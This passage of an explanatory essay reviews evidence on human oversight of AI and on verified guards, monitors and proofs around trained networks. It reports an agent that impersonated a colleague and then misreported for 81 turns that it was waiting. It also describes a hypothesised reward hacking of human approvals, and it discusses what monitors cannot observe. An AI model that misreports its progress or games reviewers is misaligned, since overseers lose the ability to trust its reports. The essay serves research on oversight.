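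A year later, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simpler flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97% of them. When the instruments contradicted the aid's instructions, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

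Experience helps people catch a system's errors, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

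Reviewers may also miss a larger share of a system's mistakes because it makes so few. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated luggage for weapons and tools. They missed 7% of these items when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. Suppose a network that decides benefit claims makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. If caseworkers check every file but miss 30% of the mistakes, 30 families will still get the wrong decision.

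None of these effects requires a trained network. The aids in the flight experiments followed a script, and Dratsch's team had chosen the AI's ratings in advance. People who check an accounting program's output are at risk too, though they can add up the figures themselves.

The AI Act's focus on awareness looks rather optimistic. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. Working in pairs did not help with either kind of error. The Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which should be better than having them check it together. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on suppliers does not adequately address causes of the bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it.

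### The evidence up to 2023

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most predated today's chatbots.

People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the combination did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to make a decision, and the results were better when they had to create something, such as a text. Working together improved on the people's results when they were better than the AI to begin with, but made the AI's results worse when the AI was better.

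A reviewer can catch real errors and still lower the number of correct answers. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 cases right. If a reviewer corrects four of its ten mistakes but overrules eight of its right answers, 86 are correct. In the meta-analysis, showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or its confidence, made no clear difference.

Beating both the person and the machine is a demanding standard. Gaube and colleagues distinguish it from the more modest aims of catching faulty outputs and taking over when a system fails. By their definition, oversight works if it makes harm rarer or less severe. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a few disasters could be worth having. But most of the experiments counted all mistakes equally, so they don't show how often reviewers do this.

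### Trials with language models

More recent trials have tested people working with language models, mostly from the GPT-4 generation, which today's models far exceed. In a 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide how to treat patients in difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone.

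In 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues tested a more structured approach with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each made a diagnosis, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from either assisted group.

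These results are encouraging for patients, but they don't show that doctors can catch a model's mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested that more directly in Pakistan. All 44 doctors in their trial had received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases, while the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group with correct advice and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small, but its result fits the older experiments, and it doesn't depend on how good the model was, because the researchers planted the errors.

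People without medical training can do badly even when the model is right. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than those who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. The model users often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

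Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was correct and lowered it by 15 points when the researchers had made it wrong. Paying people for right answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the drop caused by wrong chatbot answers.

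As models improve, they will be wrong less often, and many users will do better by accepting their answers. That makes it harder to justify human review on the grounds that it improves accuracy. Someone must still be accountable to the applicant for a benefit decision, but an official who approves nearly every output should not count as an independent check.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

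Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines policies that let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees or controls the final decision. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require meaningful human involvement, which can include giving officials an explanation of the output. All of these policies assume that people can carry out the required oversight.

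Green argues that people mostly can't judge an algorithm's outputs reliably, and that a rule requiring them to do so may be worse than no rule. Promising a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. If the check doesn't work, the flaws remain and the algorithm receives less scrutiny. When something goes wrong, the government can blame the official who failed to notice the error, instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it.

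He would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Article 14 partly does this by requiring oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify how many mistakes a reviewer must catch.

The argument is a reason not to treat the presence of a human reviewer as evidence that a system is safe, even when the system is a government's rule-based program. It does not prove that removing the reviewer would be safer. Some reviewers do catch errors, and an applicant with nobody to appeal to is worse off than one who faces an overworked official.

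### Agents that work faster than people can read

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as running commands or editing files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reports faster than anyone can review them, and it asks for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but people tend to stop checking requests when they approve almost all of them.

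Reviewing also gives people less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases that need a person. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland may show this. Doctors working without AI assistance found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the decline. In a randomised experiment from early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

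Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, an agent may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This would be reward hacking that exploits weaknesses in human review. They present it as a risk and don't report any actual cases.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but their evidence for a lasting decline in people's abilities is still limited and includes many self-reports. Their argument about volume doesn't depend on that evidence, since even an alert expert cannot read everything an agent produces.

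Errors in long tasks can also become hard to see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. A supervisor who read only the latest message would have seen nothing unusual.

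Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model did the analysis, and it sometimes placed the start of an error earlier than the step that human reviewers had marked as decisive. Still, the results suggest that checking an agent's work only once it is finished is often too late, and that a reviewer needs help to find the few lines in the record that matter.

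### What has improved review

If people record their own answer before they see the machine's, the machine cannot influence that first answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. People accepted wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown explanations, but they still accepted some, and they liked the most effective designs least. In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference. Deciding first seems to make people more independent, which improves accuracy only if their own judgement is good.

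Sweden's MASAI trial, which included more than 105,000 women, is some of the best evidence that a network and people can work well together. One group had ordinary Swedish breast screening, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the other group, a network scored each mammogram for risk, and the highest-scoring ones went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists could also see the places the network had marked. Their reading work fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with hardly any more false alarms. In the final results from 2026, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 under ordinary screening. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause more cancers to be missed.

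The method depends on the network correctly identifying the difficult cases. MASAI could check this against later diagnoses, and it had at least one radiologist read every image. A welfare office that reviews only the decisions its network marks as doubtful will miss the mistakes the network is confident about, so it should also review a random sample of the other files.

In 15 clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) had a language model check clinicians' notes and alert them to possible problems. The clinicians were free to ignore the alerts. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes, and OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study. But this arrangement avoids much of the trouble with automation bias, because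 clinicians form their own view before the model checks for anything they missed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that separate judges could catch most of the agent failures they studied by reading evidence the agents had ignored. They inferred this from records of earlier runs and did not rerun the systems with judges in place. A judge that is a language model may also overlook the same things as the agent.

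In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some students they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. These students made fewer automation errors than the others. Accountability can therefore improve decisions, provided reviewers have the time and authority to disagree. A target for the number of files completed would have the opposite effect.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into a system's output to test whether reviewers catch them, and giving those who miss them a break or more training. They warn that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff. They do not measure whether the method works with agents, but airport security has long tested screeners with false images of weapons. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people better at finding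 rare ones.

Planting errors would also let an organisation measure how well its oversight works. If a welfare office slips 100 wrong decisions into its caseworkers' files and they catch 70, it can estimate that they miss about 20% to 40% of mistakes like those. It could run the same test on staff who check the three-rule program, where a planted error might be a mistyped figure for a household's savings.

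## Can written rules around a trained network supply the missing guarantee?

A written check applies the same way every time, whereas a caseworker might get tired or defer to the machine. Suppose the welfare office keeps its trained network but adds a rule after it that approves any household with recorded income of at most $2,000 and savings of at most $3,000, whatever the network's output. The program can then never refuse a household within both limits, and nobody has to verify the weights to know this. The network still decides all other cases, and the rule guarantees nothing about them.

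*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) credits Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby with a general version of this idea. If engineers can offer only weak assurance for a component, such as a trained network, the design around it should compensate, for example with a guard that has strong assurance. The network produces an answer, and a guard simple enough to verify accepts or rejects it. This works best when good answers are hard to find but easy to check.

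### Switching to a verified fallback

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) traces the approach to Simplex, a design Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the machine, but if it is about to take the machine outside its safe range, a monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Engineers now call such arrangements run-time assurance. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor returns control to the AI system once it has recovered.

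The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes *v*²/(2*a*), or 40 metres. But the monitor checks only ten times a second, and the network might accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car could have covered 2 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore trigger the fallback if an obstacle is less than about 43 metres ahead.

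If a rule-based monitor overrides the network and brakes whenever waiting for the next check would leave too little room to stop, the car will stop before any stationary obstacle, whatever the network's weights are. The proof relies only on the figures for braking and acceleration, the time between checks, and a correct measurement of distance. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 69 metres to stop from about 20 m/s, so a monitor set for dry roads would act too late. The monitor also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all.

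### What the monitor can observe

If the car's distance measurement comes from the network that recognises pedestrians, the monitor gets no data about a pedestrian the network misses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore uses no AI in its example's guards and calls for an analysis of whether a sensor and a guard depend on similar input. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that monitors and fallbacks may share sensors, internal states or clocks with the system they protect, so one fault could make them all fail. A separate radar would help detect the pedestrian. Training is harder to avoid in monitors that detect unfamiliar situations, because many of them are themselves trained (*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, 2023).

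The guard also has a limit that better engineering cannot remove. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that a guard must make the same decision in any two situations that look the same to it. To guarantee that it never allows an unacceptable action, it can allow only actions that would be acceptable in every situation consistent with what it observes.

Suppose the welfare office uses a language model to write letters and a guard to block false statements. A letter contains the sentence "Your application arrived on 3 May." A guard with access only to the letter cannot check whether this is true, so it must either block every such sentence or let some false ones through. If it also has access to the office's record of arrivals, it can compare the dates. But no record would let it check whether a letter will mislead an anxious reader.

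For AI agents, this makes some rules much easier to enforce than others. In Anthropic's security exercises, described earlier, a firewall that blocked every address outside the exercise would have kept the models out of real systems, provided staff had configured it correctly. It only has to check where each connection is going. A rule against sending harmful messages to permitted addresses is much harder to enforce, because the harm depends partly on the reader, and the guard has no information about the reader.

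### Safety Nets for collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu networks compress a large table of advice for avoiding other aircraft, and researchers have proved only selected properties of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, aimed for complete agreement with the table. They worked with two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises pilots to turn, and VCAS, which advises them to climb or descend. Their method has four steps:

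1. Train networks to reproduce the advice in every entry of the table.
2. Run the networks on every entry and find the ones they get wrong.
3. Store the correct advice for those entries in a list.
4. In flight, check the list first, and use a network only if the situation is not on it.

The networks only have to memorise the table, so the researchers trained and tested them on the same entries. These were the results:

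| System | Entries in the table | Networks' average accuracy | Corrections stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 810,000 | 223 MiB |

With the corrections, both systems match their tables at every entry. A worse network would need a longer list of corrections, but the combined system would still be right every time.

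The saving in memory is less clear. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-only version of ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real system. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the Safety Nets take. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS list to 20 MiB. The networks might save much more memory on the full ACAS Xu, which the researchers estimate has about 20,000 times as many entries per network as HCAS. They have not built a version for the full system.

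A real encounter will rarely match a table entry exactly, so the Safety Net rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which would be 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. An aircraft 10,000 feet away could then be almost 800 feet to one side of the position for which the table gives advice. The guarantee doesn't establish that this advice is right for the aircraft's actual position. The original system may also give different advice, because it interpolates between neighbouring entries instead of rounding.

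A finer grid would reduce the rounding, but halving the spacing for all three inputs to an HCAS network would multiply the number of entries by about eight. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues built a Safety Net that covered whole regions between entries, using formal verification to find the regions where the network's output might differ from the table's. They did this only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft would be closest.

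Neither version checks the table itself. The table's advice comes from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft, so a mistake in that model would pass into the table, and the Safety Net would reproduce it.

### What aviation regulators will accept

Trained components don't fit the DO-178C software standard well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. As noted earlier, coverage measures also reveal little about a network.

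Under 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers of trained components must show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will work. They must also give numerical limits on how much its performance could drop on new inputs, and check the trained model against its requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets the demand for numerical limits better than statistics could, because no input within the table is new.

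The guidance also allows for networks that nobody can fully explain. If a developer cannot meet all the objectives for training and explanation, EASA suggests monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup when necessary. The backup may have to be independent of the network. It cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, so the developer must still work out what could go wrong and how serious it would be.

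Even with these protections, EASA said it would not initially accept trained components at levels A or B, where failures do the most harm. Christensen and colleagues note that wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic. A Safety Net could therefore meet the technical objectives but still be too critical for approval under this policy.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. The following June, EASA (2026) proposed a new version of its guidance that also covers symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. In September, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

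The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint standard for trained components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

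The draft divides development into two stages. Developers first train a model and check that it meets its requirements, then put it on the aircraft's computer without losing the properties they checked. The second stage matters because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate how far the aircraft copy's output may differ from the trained model's. If the requirement allows an error of 10 units and the trained model is never off by more than 7 on the test data, the copy may differ from it by up to 3.

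American regulators have started with a case where mistakes do little harm. Collins Aerospace built a small network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes, and the pilot decides whether to use them. The Federal Aviation Administration classed it as level D and agreed with the company on the evidence needed to certify it.

### Proofs that Lean can check

For some tasks, people can check the result without examining the system that produced it. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. A proof that passes is valid whether a person or a network wrote it. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) says that Lean guarantees the proofs of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, although AlphaProof cannot explain why it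 proposes a particular intermediate result.

This now works for research mathematics. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

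The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. Roughly, if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies noticeably, at least one variable must have a noticeable effect on it. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a conventional computer needs.

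Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement entered, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Confirming the meaning is fairly easy for a well-known conjecture, because many experts can compare it with the Lean version. It is harder for a theorem about a large piece of software, whose statement may depend on hundreds of definitions that few people have read.

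### Code that a model writes

If a language model writes a program for the welfare office, reviewers can inspect it, test it or prove it correct, like any other rule-based program. Once the office has approved it, the program makes the decisions without the model, so later changes in the model's behaviour cannot affect applicants.

Models can also write the proofs. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write code and prove that it met them. The models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many steps of a proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of the steps. The three sets of problems also differed, so the differences in success rate can't be attributed to the languages alone.

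Progress has been fast. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues published VERINA, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks. The best general-purpose model proved fewer than 5% of them in a single attempt. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, has since reported that its system Aristotle completed 96.8% of VERINA's proofs. These programs are short, and proving a product with millions of lines is a much larger job. But a failed attempt mostly just wastes time, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

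A checker does not protect against a faulty specification. Suppose the office wants a program that sorts applications by date, but specifies only that the dates in the output must be in order. A program that deletes every application and returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept the proof. The office also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same applications as the input. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but someone still has to compare the specification with what the office wants, which is easier than checking the whole program.

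### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine trained networks with logic, programs or other explicit symbols. Chiatti and colleagues, who favour these systems, point out that their levels of assurance vary widely. Some developers turn a rule into a penalty during training, which makes violations less likely but still possible. Others add a layer that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero. If the welfare office adds such a layer to a language model that fills in forms, the model can never enter letters in the payment box, but it can still enter the wrong amount.

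A language model can also hand a calculation to an ordinary program. Even if the program is completely reliable, the answer still depends on the model picking the right program, entering the right figures and reporting the result correctly. Chiatti and colleagues describe both the choice of tool and the use of its results as often brittle.

In GURU, a system that the American company MSBAI built for engineering and space operations, trained models suggest actions, a rules engine checks them against fixed limits, and an established physics simulation has final authority. Grosvenor and colleagues write that an AI "must never decide what counts as safe". They used GURU to set up airflow simulations for aircraft shapes that were new to it. The share of attempts in which the calculation settled on a solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. A check can reject the remaining quarter of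 attempts but cannot turn them into usable simulations.

In many proposals, a network translates camera images into symbols, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and a logical program reasons from them. The program can reason correctly and still cause a crash if the network gets the pedestrian's position wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends treating such descriptions as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth" and accounting for their uncertainty in later decisions.

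### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published in 2024. They want developers of powerful AI to provide a guarantee with three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
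- a **verifier**, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model could be a set of equations for how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand. The specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier would have to prove that it does, or at least that the probability of leaving the range is below a stated limit. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on such guarantees through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed.

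Andrew Dickson criticises this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a forum post from 2024. He argues that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model accurately enough. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a model of everything it might do in a human body.

Research on machines that already have such proofs gives this objection some support. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) analyses the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. Every type of guarantee depended mainly on how researchers simplified the system and whether their model of it was valid. Researchers stated assumptions about perception less often for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, even though a missed obstacle is an obvious cause of accidents.

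Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that a proof can avoid depending on its world model. They want the model's assumptions written down so that others can examine them, and they suggest models that include uncertainty about the world. This seems an improvement on a test score, whose assumptions are usually unstated. A model can also be made cautious, for example by treating every unfamiliar DNA sequence as dangerous, though this would block much legitimate research.

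The proposal is much more promising for a power grid than for a general-purpose assistant. Engineers have tested their grid equations for decades, and instruments can measure a grid's frequency directly. For an assistant, the world model would have to include its millions of readers, and the specification would have to define "harmless", which is the problem discussed earlier.
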